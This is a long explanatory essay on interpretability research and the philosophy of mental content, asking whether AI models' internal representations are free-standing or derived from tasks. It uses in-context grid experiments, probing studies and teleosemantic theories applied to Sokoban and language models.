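An item's nearest neighbours in a small collection may not be very close to it. If an apple and a pear are the only fruit in the collection, two models can agree that the pear is the apple's nearest neighbour because there is no better candidate. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When the collection contains many cars, a vision model may match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make.

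Agreement stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement at least partly to the changing scale of the test, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. That explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion about details, but it means the low score does not contradict the higher one in the original study.

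The trend with capability may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones matched vision models less closely than the earlier trend predicted from their scores on reasoning tests. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction instead.

Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to species with different Umwelten, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual world of each kind of animal. They also cite Gibson's view that what an animal can do shapes what it perceives. But their results suggest that the kind of input affects a model's representations more than the task does, since models with different objectives had much more in common than models with different kinds of input. In the larger collections, pairs of models that received the same kind of input still shared 35% to 62% of their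 neighbours. One pair was CLIP, which learned to match images with text, and a vision model that learned from images alone.

### What similar geometry leaves open

Even if two models gave every object the same neighbours, this would not establish what the models represent. A vision model might put the apple next to the peach because both are round and reddish, while a language model might do so because both words often appear near "ripe". The neighbours would overlap just as much if both models represented the apple and the peach as fruit.

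In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue, against the Platonic hypothesis, that correlation alone does not determine which of several things an internal state represents. A state that responds to dogs also responds to the light they reflect, and perhaps to a horse in poor light. Philosophers call this Fodor's disjunction problem. Comparing the geometry of two models doesn't solve it, because both may have states with the same ambiguity. Landau and Keren think that a state's content depends partly on how the system uses it, and question whether it makes sense to assess content without reference to any task.

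Their objection is strongest against the claim that models are discovering the structure of reality. As they acknowledge, it does not undermine the more modest claim that models develop similar statistical structures. They also call the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found "task-relevant", which goes too far because that study measured which items were neighbours, not whether any model used those relations to perform a task.

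*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models become aligned but finds the Platonic explanation unclear. The theory's underlying reality is a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it. The formula for similarity between events partly answers this objection because it specifies what a converged representation would look like, though only for contrastive learners in an idealised world.

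The agreement may also have a more ordinary source, the training data. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data should produce a broad match in categories. Human purposes also shape those data. People photograph things that matter to them, usually with one object in the centre, and write captions that name it at the level of detail they find useful. Models could therefore share the category "plate" because people eat from plates, whether or not the environment favours that category. Such a category would still derive from a task, but from a human task rather than the model's own.

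A defender of natural abstractions could reply that human categories follow divisions in the world. This is plausible for apples but less so for plates. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need systems that learn from data people did not select and that pursue goals unlike human ones. Robots that gather their own experience would come closer to this than models trained on captions and photographs. But in 2024, Huh and colleagues had not yet seen the same level of convergence in robotics. They attributed this partly to expensive, slow hardware, which limits the amount and variety of training data.

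## Representations that are present but not used

Two models can represent objects in the same arrangement even if neither uses that arrangement for anything. This looks like the clearest case of a representation that is independent of use, since the arrangement describes objects and no task depends on it.

Baker and colleagues distinguish four aspects of a representation: an internal state carries information about something, the information is useful for the system's goals, its format is usable, and the system uses it. Suppose a robot has to fetch an apple from one of seven boxes. A state carries information about the apple if it varies with the apple's location. That information is useful for fetching the apple, but not for fetching a clock. Its format is usable if a simple calculation, such as a weighted sum, can extract the location. The robot uses the state only if changing it could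 send the arm to another box. A state could meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth, for example if it appears only in a late layer, after earlier layers have chosen the box.

Computer scientists often call any state that carries information a representation, while some philosophers reserve the word for states that the system uses.

### A grid hidden in a list of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), studied a structure that a language model forms while reading its prompt. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid and made a list of words by repeatedly moving from one word to a random neighbour. Llama 3.1 8B received only this list and had to predict the next word. Any neighbour of the current word was a valid answer.

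For each word, the researchers averaged the activations from its recent occurrences, then plotted the averages in the two dimensions along which they varied most. Once the walk was long enough, the plot resembled the grid. When the researchers arranged words in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of the ring in a later one, which matched the walk.

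They measured the match with Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 if they are not. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It would also be low if all the words had nearly the same activations, so later studies divide it by the sum over all pairs. For example, suppose four words form a line, apple–car–bird–water, and a network places them at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on one dimension. The squared distances between neighbours add up to 3 and those between all pairs to 20, which gives 0.15. If the network places them at 0, 3, 1 and 2 instead, the result is 14/20, or 0.70.

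As the walk got longer, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first, which allows it to make valid predictions.

Andy Arditi offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Some copy information about each word to the position after it. Others, called induction heads, use this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. Together they apply a rule such as "if 'bird' followed 'apple' before, predict 'bird' after 'apple'". On a random walk, this rule always predicts a neighbour of the current word, so the model doesn't need a map.

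The same heads could produce the grid as a by-product, because they mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which is always its neighbour on the grid. Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. A plot of the results showed the grid.

When Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads in Llama, accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-word heads reduced accuracy to about 0.30 and broke up the grid. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left accuracy at about 0.85. The grid alone is therefore not enough for accurate prediction. It could still contribute, and Arditi can't fully explain why it appears only late in the walk even though the previous-word heads are active from the start.

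There is also evidence that the model uses the structure. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave the same model walks on a grid and on a ring. In late layers, replacing the activations at the last word of a ring run with those from a grid run shifted the model's preference almost entirely to grid neighbours. Adding a single direction, the average difference between grid and ring runs, produced 45% of the full shift, while random directions had almost no effect. They conclude that the model both copies from its context and represents the structure. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also concludes that copying is not the whole explanation, based on tests on a 6 × 6 grid. However, late activations at the last word may already contain the predicted next word, in which case replacing them transfers the answer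 regardless of how the model reached it.

### Asking for a step on the grid

A model can continue a walk by copying, so this task is a poor test of whether it uses the grid. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues asked whether the grid is readable but unused when a task requires more than copying. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

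The first test changed only where the walk appeared in the conversation. The models continued the walk reliably when it was part of their own reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting markers separated it from the answer. The walk's structure was still at least as clear in their activations as when it was in their reply. The failures would fit Arditi's account, because the last thing the models read is no longer a word whose successor they can copy.

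In the second test, the model received a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it on the grid. It then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4 × 4 grid, models were right about 40% of the time for rules of one or two steps. They did worse on most other grid tasks.

Even 40% accuracy is little evidence that the models used the grid, because simpler strategies are right 33% of the time under both rules. Under the one-step rule, a model can choose any neighbour seen in the walk. Under the two-step rule, 13 of the 16 words appear in the six examples and the question and can't be the answer, so a model can guess among the other three.

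The models could often work out the rule itself. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some were more than 75% accurate on the 4 × 4 grid. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk. The models trained on RePlace left objects' locations where they had read them, and these models similarly seem not to carry the grid's structure from the walk into the examples. Neither longer walks nor added solved problems with the same grid and words helped.

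These results don't fully distinguish between a record the model doesn't use and one whose format it can't use. A list gives the model the coordinates as numbers, but after the walk, the model represents them as distances between activations, which it may be unable to use for this purpose.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did much better than the other models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models performed almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Limiting Pro's reasoning generally made it perform worse, but turning off Flash's reasoning sometimes made it perform much better. The researchers couldn't see these models' activations,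 so the failures could mean that the models represented the grid but didn't use it, or that they never fully represented it. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

### Practice on other grids

By September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues had found a way to improve models' performance on the two-step rule without retraining them (*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, 2026). They put up to 32 solved demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, examples and answer, with the words (mostly names of fruit) in new places, so a model could learn what kind of problem it had to solve but couldn't copy the answer.

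Accuracy rose on five kinds of grid in all nine models tested, which came from seven families. It also rose when the demonstrations came from grids of a different shape. GPT-6.1 Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations, although the researchers had turned its reasoning off. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus also improved substantially.

The demonstrations did not make the grid easier to read. The researchers trained probes to place words on a plane so that neighbours were close together. They scored each probe by how often it placed a random pair of neighbours closer together than a random pair of other words, so guessing would score 0.5. In the last layer of Qwen3 4B, the score was 0.76 without demonstrations and 0.74 with 16.

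The demonstrations changed where the grid lay in the activations. A probe trained without demonstrations scored only 0.66 when tested with 16. The researchers also measured the overlap between the directions that different probes used, on a scale from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for the same plane. The overlap was 0.19 between no demonstrations and 16, but 0.88 between 16 and 32, so the representation shifted over the first 16 demonstrations and changed little over the next 16.

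To test whether the models used the grid, the researchers repeatedly removed the probe's directions from the models' representations of the words in the final walk, and compared the effect with that of removing random directions. The table shows how much each removal reduced the log probability of the right answer on the 4 × 4 grid. A reduction of 0.1 means the probability fell by about 10%.

| Model | Grid removed, no demonstrations | Random removed, no demonstrations | Grid removed, 16 demonstrations | Random removed, 16 demonstrations |
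|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Across three models and five grids, removing the grid did more harm than removing random directions in one of 15 cases without demonstrations, and in nine of 15 with 16 demonstrations. With demonstrations, the harm from removing the grid increased relative to the harm from removing random directions in all 15 cases, significantly in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make models use the grid more, though still only partly.

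The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the count. With demonstrations, removing random directions became less harmful in every case, while removing the grid became more harmful in eight cases and less harmful in seven. Much of the shift therefore comes from random removals doing less harm. However, the procedure removed only part of the grid (a new probe still scored 0.69 in Qwen3 4B's last layer), so the models may depend on the grid more than the test shows.

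Better use of the grid explains only part of the gain in accuracy, because demonstrations also teach a model to rule out words that the examples have already used. When the researchers shuffled the final walk, which removes most of the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models remained nearly as accurate. The three closed models lost much more accuracy, so they must have relied on the order of the walk. Most models, especially the larger ones, also beat chance at choosing among the last three candidates.

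The two studies suggest that structure can form before the task that uses it, and that practice at the task makes the structure usable. Similarly, in Munakata's account, an infant's memory of a hidden toy can guide looking before it can guide reaching. The grid still depends on a task, however, because it forms while the model predicts the next word, perhaps as a by-product of copying. It describes where each word is without reference to the two-step rule, but practice affects whether the model can use it for that rule.

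### A readable record and a wrong answer

A probe can also find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. *FactoryBench* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3 4B detected faults in industrial machines with 83% accuracy, although the model did not reliably report them. The model may have the information and not use it, but this result alone does not establish that.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show how a network's record of the right answer can affect its output without changing the answer it chooses. Suppose a network has to choose between answers A and B. It always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The network always chooses A, even though its score for B depends on which answer is right.

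One study looked for unused representations in Pythia 1.4B, a language model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The prompt paired six names with six tasks, added some distracting words, and asked for the task that belonged to one of the names. Early in training, the model got 330 of 400 questions wrong, and a probe of the model's internal activations found the right answer in 23% of those cases, compared with 17% for guessing among the six tasks. By the end of training, the model got 272 wrong, and the probe found the right answer in 83% of them.

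One test of whether the output had lost this information compared two decoders, one trained on the model's final internal state and the other on its scores for the possible answers. On the fully trained model's mistakes, the decoder with access to the internal state had no detectable advantage. The test was small, with one model and little training data, but it gave no sign that the information was missing from the scores.

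They also tried to correct the mistakes by pushing the activations towards the right answer:

| Training step | Mistakes | Corrected by pushing towards the right answer | Corrected by pushing towards the probe's answer | Corrected by a random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, the model responded strongly when researchers pushed it towards the right answer, although a probe could find that answer in only 23% of the cases where the model was wrong. This suggests that the model became able to respond to a record before it could reliably form one, the reverse of the order in the grid experiments. The comparison is loose because the probes read different layers at different stages, and the model may not normally use the directions along which the researchers pushed it.

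### Features that networks keep without needing them

Networks also carry information that their task has never required. Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen showed this in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) by training networks on artificial images and controlling which features predicted the label. Training strengthened the features that mattered for the task but only partly suppressed the others. A network trained to recognise shape, for example, could still carry information about colour.

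Unused representations need not serve a hidden purpose. They may come from the input or the network's architecture, as *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) points out, or from shared weights, like Othello-GPT's representations of irrelevant squares.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the information that probes had found in a language model and measured the effect on its behaviour. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that how well a probe detects a property need not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

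Even among features that a network uses, some are much more prominent than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to output two features of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can calculate and a hard one that requires a more complicated calculation. The network calculated both perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5%.

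A feature's share of the variance in a layer's activations depends on how far it moves them, while its effect on the output also depends on the weights later applied to it. If one feature shifts the activations by 3 in either direction and another by 1, the first accounts for nine times as much variance. The next layer can give them equal influence by using a weight three times as large for the second.

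One cause of the imbalance is that networks usually learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. Another cause is that a network can calculate a hard feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity. For example, to calculate whether exactly one of two switches is on, a network can divide up the four combinations in more than one way before it combines the results.

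Many methods for finding object representations look for the largest patterns of activity. If an object's position is easy to calculate and its role in a plan is hard to calculate, the position could dominate the activations even if both mattered equally to behaviour. The network would then appear to rely more on task-independent representations than it does.

Similar geometry can also be a misleading sign that two models perform similar calculations. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature had representations very similar to those of a network trained only on the easy one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks had representations that were less similar to one another than to those of networks trained on easier tasks.

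The most visible structure in a model's activity may not be the one relevant to its predictions. Park and colleagues also arranged the days of the week in a ring, but in the wrong order. The two largest dimensions of Llama's activity still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. But given enough of the sequence, the model predicted according to the new order.

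Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, which means computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case of this mismatch. Such a system could use its record of an object at every step, even though the record would look like noise to anyone without the key.

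## What makes an internal state about an object

Researchers may know that a network uses an internal state without knowing what the state is about. Suppose a state in a vision system activates 100 times, 95 times in front of a dog and five times in front of a horse in poor light. Most people would say that the state represents dogs and that the system made five mistakes. But if a state represents whatever it correlates with best, this one represents the mixed category "dog, or horse in poor light", which was present all 100 times, and the system made no mistakes.

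This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised against the simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it. On that theory, anything that would cause a state by mistake becomes part of what the state represents, so no state can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that the problem also arises without mistakes. If Mick's talk of a childhood dog reminds Scott of a childhood cat, the talk causes Scott's thought, but the thought is about the cat.

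The Sokoban network described earlier is a harder case. For each square, it has a state, here called the left-state, that normally comes on when the agent will next push a box left off that square. The left-state can come on even though the box never goes left, because the network sometimes replaces a blocked route.

The left-state correlates with the box's later movement, the agent's push, an open route leading left to a target, and the arrangement of walls and boxes that switches the state on. A future push can't cause a present state, so under the simple causal theory the state would be about the arrangements on the board that switch it on, including those where the route is blocked. Under the main alternatives, what the state is about depends on its function or on how it fits into a larger structure.

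### Content from function

Teleosemantics explains what an internal state is about in terms of the state's function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but their function is to pump, because pumping helped past animals survive and so explains why animals still have hearts. A heart that stops pumping still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, if a state's function is to carry information about dogs, a horse that activates it causes an error. Most teleosemantic theories derive functions from natural selection, and several also allow learning to create them.

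Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his later version, roughly, a state gets this function when learning makes it cause a certain movement because it indicates some condition. In Sokoban, reward would have strengthened the link between the left-state and leftward pushes because the state tended to come on when an open route to a target led left. Its content would be that such a route exists. That content is purely descriptive, because the push is an effect of the state, not part of its content.

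Dretske's strict definition, however, says that a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds every time the state occurs, at least in the circumstances where learning took place. If the left-state came on for blocked routes during training, it never indicated open ones in this sense. The theory would need a looser standard to apply to a network that learns through trial and error.

Dretske found another difficulty in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them upward, which kills them. The bacteria have then made an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Their history fits both descriptions of the function.

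In 1986 Dretske argued that a creature's internal state can represent a distant condition, rather than the signs of it, if the creature can keep learning new signs, because no fixed list of signs then matches the state's function. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so the list is fixed in the end. The same objection applies to a network whose training has ended. One of its internal states might mean that an open route leads left, or only that the board shows one of the patterns that accompanied such routes in training.

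Ruth Millikan holds that a representation's content depends on its consumers, the systems that use it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in a 2016 collection, explains this with monkeys that respond to one another's calls. It identifies the content of a call with the circumstance in which the listener's response would help it survive. The consumers of the left-state are the parts of the network that choose the agent's moves. Their response, pushing the box left, helps to solve the level only if the push belongs to a workable solution. On this theory, the state is a pushmi-pullyu representation because it both describes the push as workable and directs the agent to make it.

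Nicholas Shea's theory also relies on function but focuses on how the system succeeds. Shea treats representations as internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact in internal processes that help the system perform a task. The task must be a task function, an outcome that the system produces reliably and that selection, learning or design has stabilised. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) illustrates this with Shea's example of a frog that snaps at little black flying things. The habit persisted because these things were usually nutritious flies, so a frog that catches something little, black and flying but inedible has failed.

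The Sokoban network's task function is to get boxes onto targets. The correlation between the left-state and the box's next movement helps explain its success, because the network extends a planned route from the square on the box's left, which works only if the box will be there. On this reading, the state means that the box goes left. It is descriptive when the network uses it to work out the next step of the route, and directive when the network uses it to choose a move.

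### Content from structure

According to structural accounts, a set of internal states represents a set of things partly because relations among the states match relations among the things. They match in the sense that there is a mapping f from states to things such that whenever the internal relation R holds between states a and b, the outside relation S holds between f(a) and f(b).

The best-known example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short route before the rat moves.

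Artiga (2024) explains that philosophers use the concept of structural representation to identify processes that are hard to explain without representations. But structural matches are easy to find. Three internal states ordered by strength match any three things that can be ordered, such as boxes by weight or cities by population. Most structural accounts therefore add that the system must use the match, and that the system's success must depend on how close the match is. Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their shades might match some pattern in the surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they represent nothing.

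In Sokoban, the relevant structure is the chain of push-states across neighbouring squares, which matches the order of the steps a box will take. The left-state stands for one step in that chain. Whether it is descriptive or directive depends on how the network uses it, not on the match alone, just as a line on a map can record a walk or mark a route to follow.

The accounts give different verdicts if the agent carries out a planned push to the left and the box gets stuck against a wall:

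| Account | What the left-state means | Kind of content | Verdict when the box gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | An open route to a target leads left | Descriptive | False |
| Millikan | Pushing left works, so push left | Both | False as a description, obeyed as an instruction |
| Shea | The box goes left | Both, in different uses | True, and obeyed |
| Structural | This step of the box's route goes left | Depends on use | This step matches, the rest of the route does not |

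These are the most natural readings, though defenders of any of the theories could dispute the details. Bush and colleagues labelled squares by what the agent later did, which fits the reading based on Shea's theory. To test the readings based on Dretske and Millikan, researchers would need labels for whether each push could be part of a solution. The two sets of labels would differ mainly on levels the agent fails to solve.

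None of these theories is generally accepted. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on the Brains Blog, describes a conversation with three philosophers who thought nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thought the theories had made important progress.

### Whether training is the right kind of history

In the Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and, by pure chance, produces an exact duplicate of a living man. Swampman walks and talks like the original, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped him. Teleosemantic theories derive content from history, so they imply that his internal states have no functions and are not about anything. Critics regard this strange consequence as a reason to reject such theories.

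Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content at first. Without a history of selection or learning, nothing makes some of Swampman's outcomes successes and others failures, so there are no mistakes for misrepresentation to explain. But his states begin to acquire functions once he starts to learn from feedback. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this reply to a language model whose random initial weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. They hold that the untrained copy's states would have no content, but that even brief training could begin to provide some.

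An untrained duplicate of the Sokoban network would solve the same levels as the original, and the same edits would change its route, so knowing its history would not help predict its next move. But the original's training does explain why its states fit the game so well, whereas the duplicate's fit would be a coincidence. Researchers can predict or control a network without settling this dispute, but they need some standard of success to say that it has made an error.

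Training gives a network the history of stabilisation that Swampman lacks, because it repeatedly keeps changes that improve the score. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that this makes task functions easier to specify for machine learning models than for organisms. Modern language models make this harder because developers train them in several stages with different objectives. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as stabilisation, because the weights don't change.

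Coelho Mollo and Millière consider another unlikely case, in which two models end up with identical weights, one after learning only to predict text and the other after further training for accuracy. On their view, some states could have content in the second model but not in the first. If so, researchers who knew all of a network's weights would sometimes also need its training record to determine what its states represent.

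### The dispute over language models

Questions about what a language model represents assume that it uses representations at all. Yetman asks whether language models do, or whether they work like enormous look-up tables, which store inputs with suitable outputs. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12, for example, cannot give the answer to 13 × 13. Yetman argues that a model that succeeds on inputs unlike its training examples is therefore probably using representations.

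One of Yetman's examples is an experiment on colour by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022). They gave a language model the codes and names of 60 colours from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. To rule out the possibility that the model had memorised which name goes with which code, they rotated the colour space so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model then scored 36%, compared with 13% when they assigned names at random.

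The main objection is that a model could retrieve approximate matches instead of exact ones. A translation system that has stored the French for "kitten" might handle "kitty" because both words contain the letter pairs "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman replies that such a system uses representations when it compares new inputs with stored features. This is a fair reply, but the conclusion establishes little, because the system represents spelling and may represent nothing about cats. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text.

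Harding sets out three criteria for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. In an invented example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model has mistaken the noun "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state in the model can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

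A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers would change the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, without removing information about other properties, and check whether the model performs worse. This is hard to do exactly because the same activations can carry information about several properties. In BERT, removing information about which nouns are plural could also damage information about the sentence's structure.

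In Harding's test, researchers choose the task by specifying a set of inputs and a measure of good output. Yetman objects that this makes representation relative to one task. A map of Toronto explains how someone can travel from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they can travel between any other two points in the city. If we count it as a representation only for the first trip, we lose part of the explanation. However, Harding aims to provide a workable test, and researchers can repeat it with other tasks. If the same state passes the test for fetching, avoiding and counting, they have evidence that it serves more than one purpose.

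Yetman also rejects the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly would serve a driver who uses only highways, so an inaccurate representation need not cause failure. But we still need to explain error, since we can call the map inaccurate only because we already know that it represents Toronto.

### Whether text can connect a model to the world

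Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models do represent the world. In their account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying it. A model's state has this function if training selected it for carrying that information. A model trained on text can carry information about the world indirectly, because people who deal with the world write the text. Similarly, most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

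Their main argument for the second condition concerns the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If they prefer accurate answers, success depends on the world and not only on which words usually follow which. Internal states that help the model succeed in this way acquire the function of tracking the facts.

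Jumbly Grindrod (2024), as quoted in the paper, objects that such a marginal procedure can't determine whether a model has content, because models are already impressive without the procedure. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance is separate from content, since simple organisms can have states with content and a system could produce impressive results without any.

A stronger objection is that raters reward answers they believe, even when those answers are false. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but few people have heard the news. A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" still predicts what people usually write, but it gives the wrong capital, and raters who hadn't heard the news would reward it. So the training might select states that track what raters believe instead of the facts. Only cases where raters' beliefs differ from the facts can show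 which of the two explains the model's success.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their clearest example is Othello-GPT. Williams is more cautious, because training a model to predict text rewards probable text even when it is false. The model might represent true facts to help it predict text, but it might also rely directly on patterns among words. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate texts that their makers have constructed, rather than the world directly.

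Williams asks whether structural accounts can settle what an internal state is about. Researchers have found that the arrangement of a model's activations matches similarities between colours, the locations of cities and the order of historical events. But the structure of text about colours also resembles the structure of the colours. A model could use the match between its activations and the text, and the match with the colours would then be a side effect.

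Williams therefore proposes adjusting a model's activations to match either the facts or the patterns of word use more closely, then comparing the effects on its performance. The test needs cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, Canberra. Researchers should measure whether the model's answers become more probable if it was trained only to predict text, and whether they become more correct if it was trained to be accurate.

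Yida Chen and colleagues came close to this test in 2023. They pushed two language models' activations away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. But they did not test whether disturbing activations that track word use would do similar harm. They also scored the answers for truth, although the models had learned only to predict text. The experiment shows that the disturbed activations affect the models' answers, but not whether they represent places.

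Contact with objects does not by itself determine whether a system's states are about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot. The model does not learn from the robot's successes and failures, so connecting it to the robot gives its states no new content. In OpenVLA, by contrast, training adjusts the network to produce successful movements, which can give its states functions that concern physical objects. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents of such states may be partly alien, because a network can track what matters for prediction or control without dividing the world as people do.

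A commenter on that post, Wolfgang Stegemann, objects that people supply all the meaning, because they write the text, choose the objective and interpret the output. He argues that a thermometer understands nothing even though its reading correlates with temperature, and that a more complicated causal chain would not change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper claims only that language models' states can refer to things, not that the models understand anything. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asks why an ordinary automatic controller, which people also tune until it works, would not have content too. A defender of the theory could accept that it does, in a very simple form, but having content would then be a much smaller achievement than many people suppose.

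### From past tasks to new ones

A representation can be free-standing, meaning that it describes an object independently of any task, even if it is about that object only because it helped the system perform a task. The task can explain why the representation has its content without being part of that content.

Suppose a rat's place cells acquired their functions entirely by helping the rat find food. The cells can still represent that one place is next to another, a fact that doesn't involve food. If the rat must now escape from a fire, it can use the same map to reach the door. Its success on the first attempt depends partly on whether the places really are next to each other, as it did when the rat was looking for food. The map has not had time to acquire a new function from escaping, so its existing content must explain the success.

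The same reasoning applies to a robot that learned to record an apple's location only in order to fetch it. If the robot can immediately use the record to avoid the apple or to tell someone where it is, the record is free-standing in content and range, though task-derived in origin.

The left-state is less clear, and the answer depends partly on the theory. If the state means that the box goes left, a network with a new goal, such as clearing boxes from a corridor, could use the same code to plan its pushes. If it means that pushing left helps to get boxes onto targets, the code is tied to the original goal. Researchers could investigate this by freezing the code and the rules for extending routes, training the rest of the network on the new goal, and checking whether it learns faster than a network without them.

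Past tasks can still limit a state's content. If every red, round fruit in the robot's training was an apple, that training may not determine whether the state represents apples or red, round fruit. The ambiguity is harmless while the robot fetches apples, but it matters when someone puts a tomato in one of the boxes. A state whose content is fixed by past tasks can reliably serve new tasks only if they depend on distinctions that mattered in the past tasks, or on distinctions that happened to correlate with those.

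Someone who ties meaning to practice, as Heidegger did, would answer that the rat's escape is not a new use, because finding food and fleeing both belong to the practice of getting around. For the rat, "next to" has no meaning apart from going from one place to another. Similarly, a record that the apple is in Box 1 is about a box only because there is a practice of putting things into boxes and taking them out. On this view, the supposedly free-standing description still depends on a practice, but a broader one than fetching.

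This answer plausibly explains where content comes from. But if the practice is broad enough to include fetching, avoiding, counting and reporting, anyone who gives this answer accepts that one record can serve all these tasks, which is the free-standing view of the record's range. A defender of practice could instead say that each new use gives the record a new meaning. It would then be hard to explain why the robot can avoid the apple on its first try, using a record it had previously used only for fetching.
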